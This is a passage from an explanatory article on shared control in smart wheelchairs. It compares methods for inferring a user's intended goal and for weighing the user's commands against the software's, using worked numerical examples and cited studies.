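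Adding the desk to the list may not be enough. If the planner gives the straight path a weight of 0.9 and the desk curve 0.1, and γ is still 0.1, the straight path scores 0.26 and the desk curve 0.10, so the planner chooses the straight path even though the user has asked for exactly the desk curve. The user could get the desk curve by asking for more than 0.69 rad/s, but someone using sip-and-puff can't give a stronger command. The designer could halve γ, and the planner would then choose the desk curve with the original command.

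Ezeh and colleagues avoid most of this because their planner takes its goal from the user's command. The command therefore counts twice, in the planner's weights and in the coupling term. Trautman criticised some blending methods for using the same input twice, because this gives the input more influence than the model justifies. Here the extra influence helps the user, but it would also amplify a mistaken command.

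Jiang, Warnell and Stone (2021) take this idea further by combining the user's and the software's input when the wheelchair chooses its next local goal, before it computes any motor command. They argue that shared control often responds poorly to the user in cluttered places because it removes the user's control at critical moments. Song and colleagues note that the alternative, planning routes to every place the user might want to go, takes a lot of computing and leaves most of the routes unused.

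Even with the right goal, the chair may not be able to park at the desk. If the next forward movement would take the footrests into a cell that the map marks as occupied by the desk, the software removes that movement from the list, whatever the value of γ. AssistMe would keep to the user's curve on the way there, for example by reducing (0.5, −0.5) to (0.2, −0.2), but it is also meant to stop the chair before the obstacle. Teodorescu and Carlson point out that a joystick shows only what the driver wants at that moment, not a longer-term aim such as getting close to a table for lunch.

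## Inferring where the user wants to go

If the software can work out that the user is heading for a doorway, it can start lining up the chair while there is still room to turn. The narrowest passage in Leblong and colleagues' trial leaves a total of 13 cm to spare if the chair goes through straight, but only about 5 cm if it goes through at a 20-degree angle and the wall is 10 cm thick. Safeguarding software reacts to the door posts, and by then the user may have to back out and try again.

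To line up early, the software needs a goal and a measure of confidence in it. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues note in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) that systems typically give more help as their confidence in the user's goal rises.

### A confidence for each target

Carlson and Demiris start with their hand-made list of targets, which the user, a therapist or a relative could draw up. Ten times a second, the software calculates a confidence for each target:

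confidence = exp(−distance) × exp(−(2/π) × heading error)

The distance is in metres. The heading error is the angle, in radians, between the direction the chair faces and the direction of the target. Each extra metre of distance, or each extra 90 degrees of heading error, cuts the confidence to 37% of its previous value.

The software then decides how to help:

1. If no target has a confidence above 0.2, the user drives without any pull towards a target, though obstacle avoidance still works.
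2. Otherwise, the target with the highest confidence wins, and the software plans a path to it. At a door, the path includes points straight out from the opening, so that the chair arrives square to it.
3. The software blends the planner's command with the user's. The planner's share equals the confidence.
4. It scales the result by how hard the user is pushing the joystick, and by the cosine of the angle between the joystick's direction and the planner's.

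The last step leaves the user in control of the speed. The chair stops when the user lets go, which plain averaging doesn't guarantee, and slows when the user and the planner disagree. It never goes faster than the user asks, which helps explain why most drivers in the pair's user study took longer with assistance.

When the chair points straight at a door, exp(−distance) exceeds the threshold of 0.2 only within 1.61 m (ln 5). At the chair's top speed of 1 m/s, help therefore starts less than two seconds before the chair reaches the door. The planner's share jumps from 0 to 20% at 1.61 m, reaches 37% at 1 m and passes 50% only at 0.69 m. When the chair is at an angle, help starts only if the distance in metres plus the heading error as a fraction of 90 degrees is less than 1.61.

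Carlson and Demiris chose the threshold of 0.2 by experiment. A lower threshold would pull the chair towards more doors that the user is only passing, and a higher one would miss more doors that the user wants. Some false pulls seem unavoidable even at 0.2. Under the formula, a chair driving along a corridor is pulled towards any listed door in the side wall whose centre is within about 80 cm of its line of travel. If the chair keeps to the middle of a corridor 1.5 m wide, that includes every listed door. The pull is weak and brief, because the confidence peaks at about 0.22.

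### With and without the desk on the list

In the doorway-and-desk case, the doorway starts with a confidence of exp(−1), or 0.37. The user's command is (0.5, −0.5) and the planner's is (0.5, 0), so the blend is about (0.5, −0.32), which widens the turn's radius from 1 m to 1.6 m. The joystick points about 32 degrees away from the planner's direction, and multiplying the speed by the cosine of that angle reduces it by 16%.

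If the desk isn't on the list, the pull towards the doorway lasts until the doorway's confidence drops to 0.2. At a distance of 1 m, the user has to turn about 55 degrees away from the doorway to reach that level. This is difficult because pushing the joystick directly sideways produces no movement under the published formula, since the cosine of 90 degrees is zero. Pushing it forward and to the right brings the chair closer to the doorway, and at half a metre the user would have to turn 100 degrees. The planner also steers back to the left, so the disagreement grows and the chair slows further.

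Reversing is easier, because the user can back along the planned path at any time, and the pull ends after 61 cm, when the confidence falls to 0.2. If the user then drives straight to the desk, the confidence for the doorway peaks at 0.19, so the chair narrowly avoids a second pull.

If the list includes the desk, the desk's confidence starts at 0.15. As the chair turns right, it overtakes the doorway's confidence at about 41 degrees, when both are 0.23. Even when the chair points straight at the desk, the desk scores only 0.24 to the doorway's 0.22, because the doorway is nearer. The winner-takes-all rule selects the higher score, however small the difference. Carlson and Demiris's trial didn't test a choice like this, since its three targets were all doorways.

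The joystick affects the confidence formula only through the chair's movement. This protects the inference from tremor, because a quick shake of the stick barely turns a heavy chair, but it also means that a deliberate push towards the desk does not count as evidence until the chair moves. Because the planner also steers, the chair's heading partly reflects the software's own guess. If the planner steers towards the doorway, the resulting movement keeps confidence in the doorway high.

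### Bayesian plan recognition

Researchers at the Catholic University of Leuven, including Demeester, Vanhooydonck and Nuttin, used the user's commands as direct evidence. Their software gives every candidate plan a probability and updates all of them with each new command. Demeester, Hüntemann and colleagues (2009), in *Augmenting information from Brain-Computer Interfaces through Bayesian plan recognition*, applied the method to a simulated wheelchair that a person drove with brain signals. A plan here was a straight path from the chair to one of 24 goals. Each goal started with the same probability, about 4%, and every update had four steps:

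1. The software redraws each path from the chair's new position. Each plan keeps its probability.
2. A user model gives the probability of each possible command if the user has that plan in mind. This one assumed that people turn the shorter way round to face their goal and then drive forward.
3. The software updates each plan's probability with Bayes' theorem, as NavChair does for its modes.
4. If the input device is unreliable, the software repeats step 3 for every command the user might have meant. It averages the results, giving more weight to likelier commands.

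Suppose the software gives the doorway a probability of 70% and the desk 30%. The invented user model below shows how one command changes the desk's probability.

| Command | Probability if the user wants the doorway | Probability if the user wants the desk | Desk's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.10 | 0.05 | 18% |
| Forward | 0.80 | 0.15 | 7% |
| Right | 0.10 | 0.80 | 77% |

For a right command, the doorway scores 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and the desk scores 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is 77% of the total. A second right command would raise the desk's share to 96%. Carlson and Demiris's method would still favour the doorway until the chair had turned 41 degrees.

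An unreliable input device slows this inference. If the brain signals indicate right with a probability of only 60%, forward with 30% and left with 10%, the average of the three rows, weighted by these probabilities, puts the desk at 50%. The estimate moves towards the correct destination, but by less than if the software treated the most likely command as certain. If it did that, a burst of noise could move the estimate just as far towards the wrong one.

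Twice a second, the brain interface distinguished three commands: turn left or right by 0.1 rad, or move forward 20 cm. Turning 45 degrees towards a desk would take eight commands, or four seconds, even with no errors. In the experiment the user did all the steering, and the software only estimated the goal. It did this rather well when the chair was near the goal. Further away, the probability spread over the goal and its neighbours, which Demeester and colleagues considered good enough for choosing helpful actions. That may be true in open space, but a doorway and a desk can be side by side and still need different turns. Demeester and colleagues give no accuracy figures, and they counted a goal as reached within 50 cm, which they acknowledge may be too loose for docking at a table.

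*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) still uses this kind of update. The software compares the user's command with what the robot would do for each goal, and the closer the match, the higher the probability it gives that goal. It then averages the robot's actions for all the goals, weighted by their probabilities. If a wheelchair did this and the doorway and the desk were equally likely, it could again head for the door frame between them.

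It seems wiser for the software to do less when the goals are almost equally likely. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) bases the robot's share of control on entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread across the goals. With two goals, entropy is 1 bit at 50–50 and about 0.2 bits at 96–4. The operator has direct control when entropy is high, and the robot takes over as entropy falls.

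### Inputs the user didn't intend

All these methods treat a command as a clue to what the user wants, but some commands are accidents. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020) models such accidents for a sip-and-puff switch with four inputs: hard and soft sips, and hard and soft puffs. Users control both movement and mode changes with these inputs. Fatigue, stress or saliva in the straw can turn one input into another.

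In one test, the person saw an action and identified the input that would produce it, which measured how well they had learned the controls. In another, they tried to give a particular input, such as a soft puff, while the software recorded the sensor's measurement. The software combined these results with an estimate of what the person was likely to do next to calculate the probability of each intended action. If the most likely action differed from the measured one and the probabilities had low entropy, meaning little uncertainty about the intended action, the software either blocked the input or replaced it with the one the person probably meant.

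Suppose a soft puff drives a wheelchair forward and a hard puff turns it right. One in five of the user's soft puffs registers as hard, and nine in ten hard puffs register correctly. If the situation makes "forward" 90% likely before the sensor measures a hard puff, the probability that the user meant to go forward is 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9), or 67%. If "forward" is 98% likely beforehand, that probability rises to 92%, with most of the certainty coming from what the software expected before the puff.

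Ten people tried both forms of assistance while moving a point along set paths on a screen. The assistance significantly reduced the time they took, the number of mode changes and their workload. However, set paths make it easy to tell a slip from a deliberate command. In the doorway-and-desk case, the software expects the user to drive forward, so a deliberate turn towards the desk would look like a slip. If the software replaced that command, the chair would continue towards the doorway. Blocking the command would be a safer mistake, because the chair would do nothing and the user could try again.

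The limited set of commands may be part of the problem, along with the devices themselves. In a pilot test, Gopinath and colleagues restricted a joystick and a head array to the same commands as the sip-and-puff switch. People then used all three devices in much the same way, and did worse with the joystick and head array than with their usual controls. Having fewer commands also gives the software less evidence of where the user wants to go, since "right" on a switch could mean any goal on that side of the room.

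### Missing goals and changes of mind

The Bayesian probabilities assigned to the listed goals must add up to 1. If the doorway is the only goal on the list, its probability is 100% wherever the user steers, and the entropy, which measures uncertainty about the goal, is zero. A robot that takes over when entropy is low would then take the most control when its list is incomplete. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control* avoids the issue by assuming that the operator's goal is always on the list. Carlson and Demiris's threshold does allow for a user who wants none of the targets.

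A Bayesian system can do the same with an extra plan called "something else", under which every command is equally likely. If this plan starts with a probability of 30% and the doorway with 70%, two "right" commands raise "something else" to 83% under the user model above. The software still can't identify the desk as the user's goal, but the 83% is a good reason for it to stop steering for the doorway.

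A user who changes their mind poses a different problem, because the software has correctly accumulated evidence for a goal that no longer applies. In step 1 of the Leuven method, every plan keeps its full probability from one moment to the next. If a long approach has made the doorway 99.9% likely, it takes four right commands for the desk to become more likely. If the designer never lets the desk's probability fall below 5%, two are enough, but then two accidental inputs can also change the goal. *Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* includes an adjustable weight to balance stability against responsiveness, and the best setting surely depends on how often the user's hand slips.

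### Following the user's gaze

People often look where they are about to go, and many who can't use their hands can still move their eyes. But people also look at places they don't want to go. A wheelchair that goes wherever the user looks would turn towards a desk if the user glanced at it on the way to the door. Researchers call this the Midas touch problem.

Bremer, McIntyre and colleagues (2025), in *A BI-Directional Deep Learning Interface for Gaze-Controlled Wheelchair Navigation*, trained a neural network to distinguish looks that signal intended movement from those that don't. Twenty people without motor impairments drove through virtual scenes with a joystick while the researchers tracked their eyes. The researchers counted a look as a sign of intended movement if it fell close to the path the person took over the next ten seconds. The network classified 78% of looks correctly. A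 much simpler rule, which treated looking down at the ground as a sign of intended movement, was correct for 71%. Adding brain signals did not improve the network's accuracy.

The network did much worse in unfamiliar conditions. When Bremer and colleagues trained it on a forest task and tested it on following a path, its accuracy was 62%. When they swapped the two tasks, it was 55%, not much better than chance. Farhadi and colleagues note that learned methods in general do poorly on intentions outside their training data. A network trained on people crossing rooms might well misread a user trying to park.

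In a virtual driving test, 18 other people steered with their eyes while counting objects beside the path. With the network, they steered more smoothly and pointed the chair more accurately than when the chair simply followed their gaze, but they didn't stay significantly closer to the path. With the system on a real wheelchair, users could also steer by eye while looking at things to the side.

### Letting a vision-language model propose the goals

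A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can generate the list of goals itself. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) used one on a wheeled robot with two arms. The model takes the camera image and lists plausible actions, such as approaching a door or picking up a jar. A second model compares the list with a record of the user's recent driving and selects the most likely action. The software runs the same query several times in parallel and suggests an action only if enough of the answers agree. The user then accepts or refuses with a key press.

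Thirteen able-bodied people used the robot for three household tasks. They succeeded 88.9% of the time with this help and 76.4% with none. With two established ways of inferring the goal, they did worse than with no help. They succeeded 40.3% of the time when the software chose the nearest object as the goal, and 45.0% when it used a Bayesian method based on their inputs. The tasks were chosen to offer several plausible goals at each step, which is difficult for methods without common sense, but kitchens and offices do too. On the task that involved getting through a door, people succeeded 75% of the time both with the nearest-object method and with no help.

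Such a model could add the desk to the list without anyone having to enter it. The image might also help with the choice, for instance if it shows the user's laptop open on the desk. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o, and current models are far more capable. The model could still be too slow when the doorway is only two seconds away, but the user keeps driving while it works. The key press takes little effort for most people but more for someone who would have to answer by sip or puff.

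*Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) points out that these models often switch back and forth in their top choice of goal. If a wheelchair followed each new choice, it would swerve between the doorway and the desk. Requiring several answers to agree makes this less likely, but copies of one model can all make the same mistake, so the user's confirmation matters more.

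Other work, so far mainly on robot arms, combines or extends these ideas. In *Intent at a Glance*, Tay, Yan and colleagues (2026) give a vision-language model the user's gaze as a clue to the goal. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses similar models to infer goals such as "open the oven" and, unlike most earlier methods, allows the goal to change during the task.

### Asking for the goal in words

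Speech can remove much of the guesswork. *Voice-controlled autonomous navigation for smart wheelchairs using ROS-based SLAM* describes a chair that drives itself to a destination the user names. A voice interface still has to distinguish commands from conversation and handle vague commands. *VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) tests such an interface for a robot arm on a wheelchair. A language model turns each request into a structured instruction, and fixed rules then determine whether the system accepts it, rejects it or asks for clarification. The system handled 55 of 60 utterances correctly, including ambiguous ones and speech meant for someone else.

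Stop commands bypass the language model and go through a detector on the device. All 20 worked, with a median delay of 210 milliseconds. A wheelchair moving at 0.5 m/s would roll about 10 cm in that time before starting to brake. Saying "desk" would resolve the doorway-and-desk case before the chair moved, at least for people who can speak clearly and don't mind announcing where they are going.

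## When the user and the software disagree about the goal

Few people will announce every destination, and someone who has named the door as their destination may notice a free desk on the way. The software then receives a joystick command that doesn't fit its prediction, and must either filter it out as noise or obey it as a change of mind. Song and colleagues call this the action–noise dilemma. If the software filters out a command that the user meant, the chair goes to the wrong place, but if it obeys a slip of the hand, the user loses its help when they need it.

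### A slip or a change of mind

An unexpected push on the joystick can be a slip or a change of mind. Suppose a user is driving to a doorway and has a 2% chance each second of deciding to go to a desk on the right instead. A user who has decided on the desk pushes right 90% of the time, and one who hasn't pushes right by accident 5% of the time. After one push to the right, the probability of a change of mind is 0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05), or 27%. The push was probably a slip, but software that ignored such pushes would be wrong about one time in four.

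Waiting for more evidence helps with some slips but not others. If slips are independent, another push to the right in the next second raises the probability to about 87%. But a muscle spasm can last, and if one accidental push makes another 50% likely, the probability reaches only about 40%. At 0.5 m/s, the wheelchair also covers half the distance to the doorway during that extra second.

Song and colleagues add that people steer better when they are focused than when they are tired. If accidental pushes rose from 5% to 20% by the evening, one push to the right would mean a change of mind only 8% of the time. A setting that suits someone in the morning could therefore be wrong by the evening.

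### What wrong help costs

The software can decide whether to help without knowing which explanation is true. Suppose that helping towards the right goal saves 3 seconds, and helping towards the wrong one costs 12, because the user has to back out and line up again. If the predicted goal has probability p, helping saves time on average when

3p > 12(1 − p), or p > 0.8

In general, the threshold is the loss from wrong help divided by the sum of that loss and the saving from right help. In the earlier Bayesian example, the doorway starts with a probability of 70%. Helping at that point loses 1.5 seconds on average, even though the prediction is probably right. One "forward" command raises the probability to 93%, and helping then saves about 1.9 seconds on average. One "right" command instead puts the desk at 77%, which is below the threshold, so the software should wait for a second "right"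 command before steering there.

The threshold should differ between users. Someone who needs 27 seconds to back out of a doorway should get help only when the software's prediction has more than a 90% chance of being right. The rule also needs accurate probabilities. If predictions that the software rates at 90% are right only 75% of the time, helping adds 0.75 seconds on average. Carlson and Demiris's confidence scores, with their threshold of 0.2, aren't probabilities, so a designer can't use them in this formula.

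*Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) measured how much harm wrong help can do when a person controls a robot arm. Eight students controlled the robot by moving their own arms in front of a motion tracker. Each had to grasp the further of two objects, and some grasps were easy while others were hard. In half the tasks, the software predicted the correct object. In the others, it steered towards whichever object was nearest, which at first was the wrong one.

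Each user tried two kinds of help. Timid help gave the planner more control as confidence rose, but never full control. Aggressive help gave the planner full control once confidence passed a minimum. Confidence depended only on distance, so it rose as the user's arm approached the predicted object, whether or not the prediction was right.

| Prediction | Task | Faster | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
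| Right | Hard | Aggressive, for every user | Aggressive, by every user |
| Right | Easy | About the same | Opinions split |
| Wrong | Easy or hard | Timid | Timid |

Tasks took about 28 seconds on average. They took 30.1 seconds longer when the prediction was wrong than when it was right, and 19.4 seconds longer with aggressive help than with timid help. The 19.4-second difference partly reflects the study's design, because the software was wrong in half the tasks. Under the rule above, software that is wrong that often should not take over. Aggressive help might have looked much better if the software had been right 95% of the time.

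Participants also told Dragan and Srinivasa that they didn't trust the aggressive mode after seeing the robot make a mistake, and that they couldn't tell from its motion whether it had identified the right object. On some easy tasks, people preferred timid help even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. The pair's fuller account, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), concluded that arbitration should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on the particular user.

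Later research suggests that "timid" and "aggressive" are too coarse. Bowman and Zhang, in *Dimension-Specific Shared Autonomy for Handling Disagreement in Telemanipulation*, argue that giving the planner the same share of control in every direction of movement gives a robot too much control over some directions and too little over others, so they set a separate share for each. A wheelchair could do this with speed and turning rate. In the doorway-and-desk case, the user commands (0.5, −0.5) and the planner commands (0.5, 0). The user and planner agree on speed, so the software could keep helping with speed and leave the turn to the user.

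People also change how they steer in response to the assistance. In a study by Aronson and Short (2024), participants played a computer game in which they moved a ball to pop bubbles. They noticed when the assistance changed and worked out how to adapt their control to score more. A wheelchair user might likewise learn to exaggerate every turn to overcome a planner that keeps resisting their steering. Software that treated those turns as normal steering would then wrongly estimate where the user wanted to go.

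### Returning control at a threshold

One established remedy is for the software to ignore small disagreements and return control to the user when the disagreement passes a threshold. Song and colleagues cite Demeester's group in Leuven as an example. Suppose a chair returns control when the joystick points more than 30 degrees away from the planner's direction. A user who points at the desk, 45 degrees from that direction, gets control at once, but someone who can push the stick only 20 degrees to the side never gets it. A spasm that throws the stick to 90 degrees also gives control to the user, who can't steer at that moment.

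Song and colleagues object that a command beyond the threshold may still not be what the user intended, and that there is no theoretical basis for choosing the threshold. Their objection seems right for a threshold on the joystick's angle. A threshold on the goal's probability is better founded because the designer can derive it from the consequences of right and wrong help, but the probability still depends on a good model of the user's slips. Song and colleagues' software has no such threshold, and weighs its learned model of the user against the reliability of the input device.

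A Leuven doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Human-Robot Navigation*, shows how much the user model can matter. It models a driver who can't steer left. With most drivers, a forward command is evidence against a door on the left. With this driver, it may be the closest available command to a left turn, so the chair can infer little from it about which door they want. Given the right model, the chair could help the driver reach goals on the left when they intended to go there. A disagreement threshold wouldn't help this driver, who couldn't push left hard enough to trigger it. The experiment also showed that the user and the chair need two-way communication when they disagree.

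Sometimes no goal on the list explains what the user is doing. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the robot detect this, return control to the user and learn the new goal by watching them complete the task. If the desk wasn't on a wheelchair's list, the user would drive there without help the first time, which is better than being steered towards the doorway, and the wheelchair could then add the desk to its list.

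### Acting before the goal is certain

Much of this trouble arises because the software predicts the user's goal before it starts to help. If it waits for a confident prediction, the chair may already have reached the goal. Sometimes the software can help sooner, because one movement is useful for several goals. If two doors stand side by side at the far end of a lobby, driving forward brings the chair closer to both.

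A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, formalises this idea. It is a mathematical model for choosing actions when something important is hidden, in this case the user's goal. The best action is the one with the lowest expected cost across all the possible goals. Finding it exactly usually takes too much computing, so some systems use an approximation called hindsight optimisation:

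1. For each possible goal, the software calculates the total cost of each next movement as if it knew that goal was correct.
2. It averages these costs, giving more weight to likelier goals.
3. It makes the movement with the lowest average cost, updates the probabilities from the user's next command and repeats the calculation.

The table applies this to the doorway and the desk, using invented delays in seconds.

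| Next movement | Delay if the goal is the doorway | Delay if the goal is the desk | Average at 50–50 | Average if the doorway is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at full speed | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Curve towards the desk | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Straight on at half speed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the goals are equally likely, the chair slows down and keeps both within reach. Once the doorway's probability passes 83%, it goes straight on at full speed. The method averages costs rather than movements, so it produces a compromise path into the door frame only if the designer's cost function gives that path a low cost.

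Hindsight optimisation never prompts the user for the goal, even when the answer would prevent a serious mistake. Its calculation assumes that the goal will be known after the next movement, so it counts a question only as a delay.

Ghorbel, Pineau and colleagues (2018), in *A decision-theoretic approach for the collaborative control of a smart wheelchair*, built a POMDP into a wheelchair called SmartWheeler. Their model covers uncertainty about the user's intention, the command and the surroundings, so it can represent both a mistaken command and a change of mind. In tests with eight users, they found that the chair became easier to use and navigated more efficiently. The approach suits the problem, but someone still has to list the possible goals and assign a number to how bad each kind of mistake is.

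The surroundings can also reduce how often the software has to guess the user's goal. A corridor with no side doors, for example, leaves no choice of route for the user and the software to disagree about. Moustris and Tzafestas (2026) built a mobile robot that travels in front of a person with impaired mobility and infers the person's intention where the path branches and the robot can't otherwise determine which way to go.

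### Moving the goal instead of the motors

Jiang's team, whose wheelchair combines the two inputs when it chooses a local goal, uses neither a list of destinations nor a disagreement threshold. In *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle* (Jiang, Warnell and Stone, 2021), the joystick moves a point on the floor 2 m from the chair, and the planner drives towards that point:

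1. Pushing the stick sideways swings the point round the chair. The longer the user pushes, the further it moves.
2. The software calculates two pulls on the point. One continues its recent movement, using positions averaged over a second, and the other leads away from nearby obstacles.
3. It shifts the point along the combined direction to the safest place within a set distance, then smooths its movement.
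4. The planner computes a route to the adjusted point and sends its own commands to the motors, about 20 times a second.

The user's command always affects the goal but never goes directly to the motors. A brief slip also has little effect. If a full sideways push swings the goal point at 0.5 rad/s, a twitch lasting a tenth of a second moves it 10 cm, while a one-second push moves it about 1 m. Increasing that rate makes the chair respond faster but also makes a twitch move the goal further, so the designer still faces a trade-off, though a milder one.

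Jiang and colleagues tested this with 20 students, 15 men and 5 women, who drove a simulated wheelchair with a gamepad. For comparison, the students also used a system that blends motor commands the way the Málaga wheelchair does. Half started with each system. They had to follow a path marked on the floor through an empty doorway and then through one with two people standing nearby. The software couldn't detect the path. The researchers measured how far the chair strayed from it.

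At the empty doorway, the two systems performed about equally. At the cluttered one, the path turned sharply just in front of the opening, and the blending system classified that turn as unsafe and effectively discarded the user's command. Almost everyone using it failed on the first attempt. Drivers had to back up 2.29 times on average with the blending system, compared with 0.12 times with goal blending. Goal blending also kept drivers significantly closer to the path, took less time and needed less steering. There were no collisions with either system.

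These averages can't come from 20 drivers with one run each, but they would fit 17, so some runs may be missing. The path also required the kind of turn that the blending system rejects, so the experiment demonstrates the failure well but is a poor guide to how often it happens. All the drivers who backed up with goal blending had used the other system first. They said they intervened early because they expected another failure, which is another sign that people carry their distrust from one system to the next.

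Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that users have to give commands fairly often. They suspect that placing the goal further away would reduce this work but make the chair less responsive. In their simulator, the chair kept moving after the user released the joystick and stopped only when the user pulled it back. A chair for real users would need a safer way to stop.

In the doorway-and-desk case, the user has to swing the point 45 degrees to the right, which takes about 1.6 seconds at 0.5 rad/s if the chair hasn't started turning. The point then lies beyond the desk, and the pull away from obstacles is meant to bring it back to the near side. The desk doesn't have to be on a list for the user to reach it, but the planner's clearance still determines how close the chair gets.

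### Asking, or getting a clearer answer

A question can settle a disagreement if the user can answer quickly. *Design and validation of an intelligent wheelchair towards a clinically-functional outcome* describes a chair that uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) to decide when to carry out a command and when to ask a question. The chair can ask the user to repeat the command, or it can ask one of three questions about a specific detail, such as the direction. The designers penalized both wrong actions and unnecessary questions.

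With the time figures from earlier, suppose the user can answer reliably in one second and the chair can then save 3 seconds on the way to either goal. Asking saves 2 seconds overall whatever the answer, so it is better than helping immediately unless one goal is more than 93% likely. If answering by sip and puff takes 4 seconds, asking loses a second compared with not helping at all. Questions may therefore take the most time for the people whose commands are hardest to interpret.

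*Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (Gopinath and Argall, 2020) describes a way to infer the user's goal more clearly from ordinary steering. A sip-and-puff switch can't control every movement of a robot arm at once, so the user switches between control modes, each covering a few movements. (These differ from a wheelchair's assistance modes, such as door passage.) If two cups stand side by side, moving the arm left or right shows which one the user wants, but moving it up or down doesn't.

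Their software simulates each movement in both directions and predicts how the goal probabilities would change. It gives higher scores to movements that would make one goal very likely, separate the probabilities widely and put the top goal well ahead of the next. For two goals, the short-term part of the score is the highest probability multiplied by the square of the gap between them. On this part, a movement that would lead to a 90–10 split scores 0.9 × 0.8², or 0.58, and one that would lead to a 60–40 split scores 0.02. The second part measures how quickly the probabilities would keep diverging. The software then selects the control mode whose movements have the highest total score.

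The software can switch to the control mode in which the user's next command would reveal the most about their goal. For example, a wheelchair user facing one door on the left and another on the right would reveal little by driving forward and a great deal by starting to turn. In a pilot study with eight people, this kind of help significantly reduced the number of button presses, especially with limited input devices and complicated tasks. People used it in very different ways, but mostly requested it early in a task, when information about their goal is most valuable. The drawback is that switching modes changes what the next puff on a sip-and-puff device does, so the user has to notice the new mode before giving a command.

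### An override that always works

Every method described so far will sometimes guess wrong, so the user needs a way to stop the help immediately. A good override also makes it worthwhile for the software to help more often. If the user can cancel a wrong turn within a second or two, and so loses 3 seconds instead of 12, the confidence the software needs before helping falls from 80% to 50%.

The user's override must not depend on the same inference about the user's intent that it is meant to correct. If the user cancels help with a hard puff, and the software treats unexpected hard puffs as slips, it may filter out the cancellation. A separate switch, like the ones that Loke and colleagues could add to their chair, avoids this problem.

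Drivers in that study could override REACT either for 30 seconds or until they pressed the button again. The 30-second override suits someone who might forget to turn the help back on, but it could end halfway through a difficult parking manoeuvre, and REACT would start deflecting the chair again. REACT doesn't predict a destination, so the driver can disagree only with its choice of direction. Loke and colleagues left out prediction because assumptions about a user's goals may not hold across tasks, days or input devices.

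Some of this applies to other AI systems that infer a person's goal. Song and colleagues list subsea maintenance, surgery and driving among the uses of shared control, and all of them involve a choice between filtering a command and obeying it. Jiang and colleagues suggest extending goal blending to cars, where the software would also have to interpret the brake and turn signals and follow traffic rules. Mistakes can be harder for the user to catch in other systems. A wheelchair user feels a wrong turn at once, whereas someone operating an underwater robot may have to spot it on a screen.

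The user has only two seconds before the wheelchair reaches the doorway. After one second, the desk is 1.12 m away and 63 degrees to the right, so a user who cancels then can still turn and drive to it.

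## Adjusting help to how well the user drives

An override works only if the user notices the mistake and can reach the switch. Engineers at the University of Málaga wanted control to shift without a switch. Their software continuously scores the user's command and the planner's, and gives the higher-scoring command more influence over the chair. They call this collaborative control.

### Scoring two commands

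The rule that Urdiales, Peula and colleagues (2011) present in *A new multi-criteria optimization strategy for shared control in wheelchair assisted navigation* is a linear blend with an extra factor in each half:

motor command = (1 − k) × planner's efficiency × planner's command + k × user's efficiency × user's command

The number k sets the general balance. It is normally 0.5, and caregivers can raise it, for instance to 0.75 for someone in good physical and cognitive condition. Efficiency runs from 0 to 1 and is the plain average of three scores:

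- Smoothness = exp(−C × angle between the command and the chair's current direction)
- Directness = exp(−C × angle between the command and the direction of the next target)
- Safety = 1 − exp(−C × angle between the command and the direction of the nearest obstacle)

Each score has its own constant C, which sets how fast the score changes with the angle. This version of the safety score comes from *Efficiency based collaborative control modulated by biometrics for wheelchair assisted navigation*, by Fernández-Carmona, Fernández-Espejo and colleagues. Urdiales and colleagues instead measure the angle from the combined push of all nearby obstacles.

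Suppose a chair is driving along a corridor towards a target straight ahead, and the nearest obstacle is the wall directly to its left. The user steers 30 degrees to the left and the planner steers straight on. With every C set to 1 and the angles in radians, the scores are:

| | User | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Directness | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Safety | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| **Efficiency** | **0.61** | **0.93** |

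With k at 0.5, the user's command has a weight of 0.31 and the planner's has 0.47. If both commands are for the same speed, the chair heads about 12 degrees to the left, whereas an equal average would give 15 degrees.

The two weights add up to only 0.77, so the chair also slows down. Even when the user and the planner give identical commands, if each scores 0.8, the chair moves and turns at 80% of the commanded rates, so it follows the same curve more slowly. The chair is always slowed somewhat because the safety score never quite reaches 1. That is tolerable for a nervous beginner but makes a skilled driver's trips longer.

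### Why the planner is not too good

Urdiales and colleagues objected to chairs that swap control between the user and the software for two reasons. First, a swap suddenly changes the chair's path, and users who can't tell when they will lose control don't feel in charge. Second, if the software takes over at every doorway, the user never practises going through doorways and may lose whatever ability they had. Letting the user decide when to hand over control doesn't solve this, since people may stop trying at the difficult places.

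Because of the second objection, Urdiales and colleagues deliberately chose a simple planner over better ones they knew of. It treats obstacles as repelling forces and targets as attracting ones, and it tends to oscillate near door frames. A very efficient planner would outscore the user nearly everywhere, so the wheelchair would in practice drive itself. In their tests, the simple planner alone scored 92% in a corridor but only 59% at a door.

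Researchers in this field commonly worry that users will lose skill. In *Myoelectric Modeling of Joystick Control for Adaptive Smart Wheelchairs*, Yang, Rice and colleagues also warn that too much help may lead to over-reliance and weaker skills. The concern is plausible, but the Rome trials lasted minutes or hours, and only a study over months could show whether a chair's help makes its user a worse driver.

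### The trials in Rome

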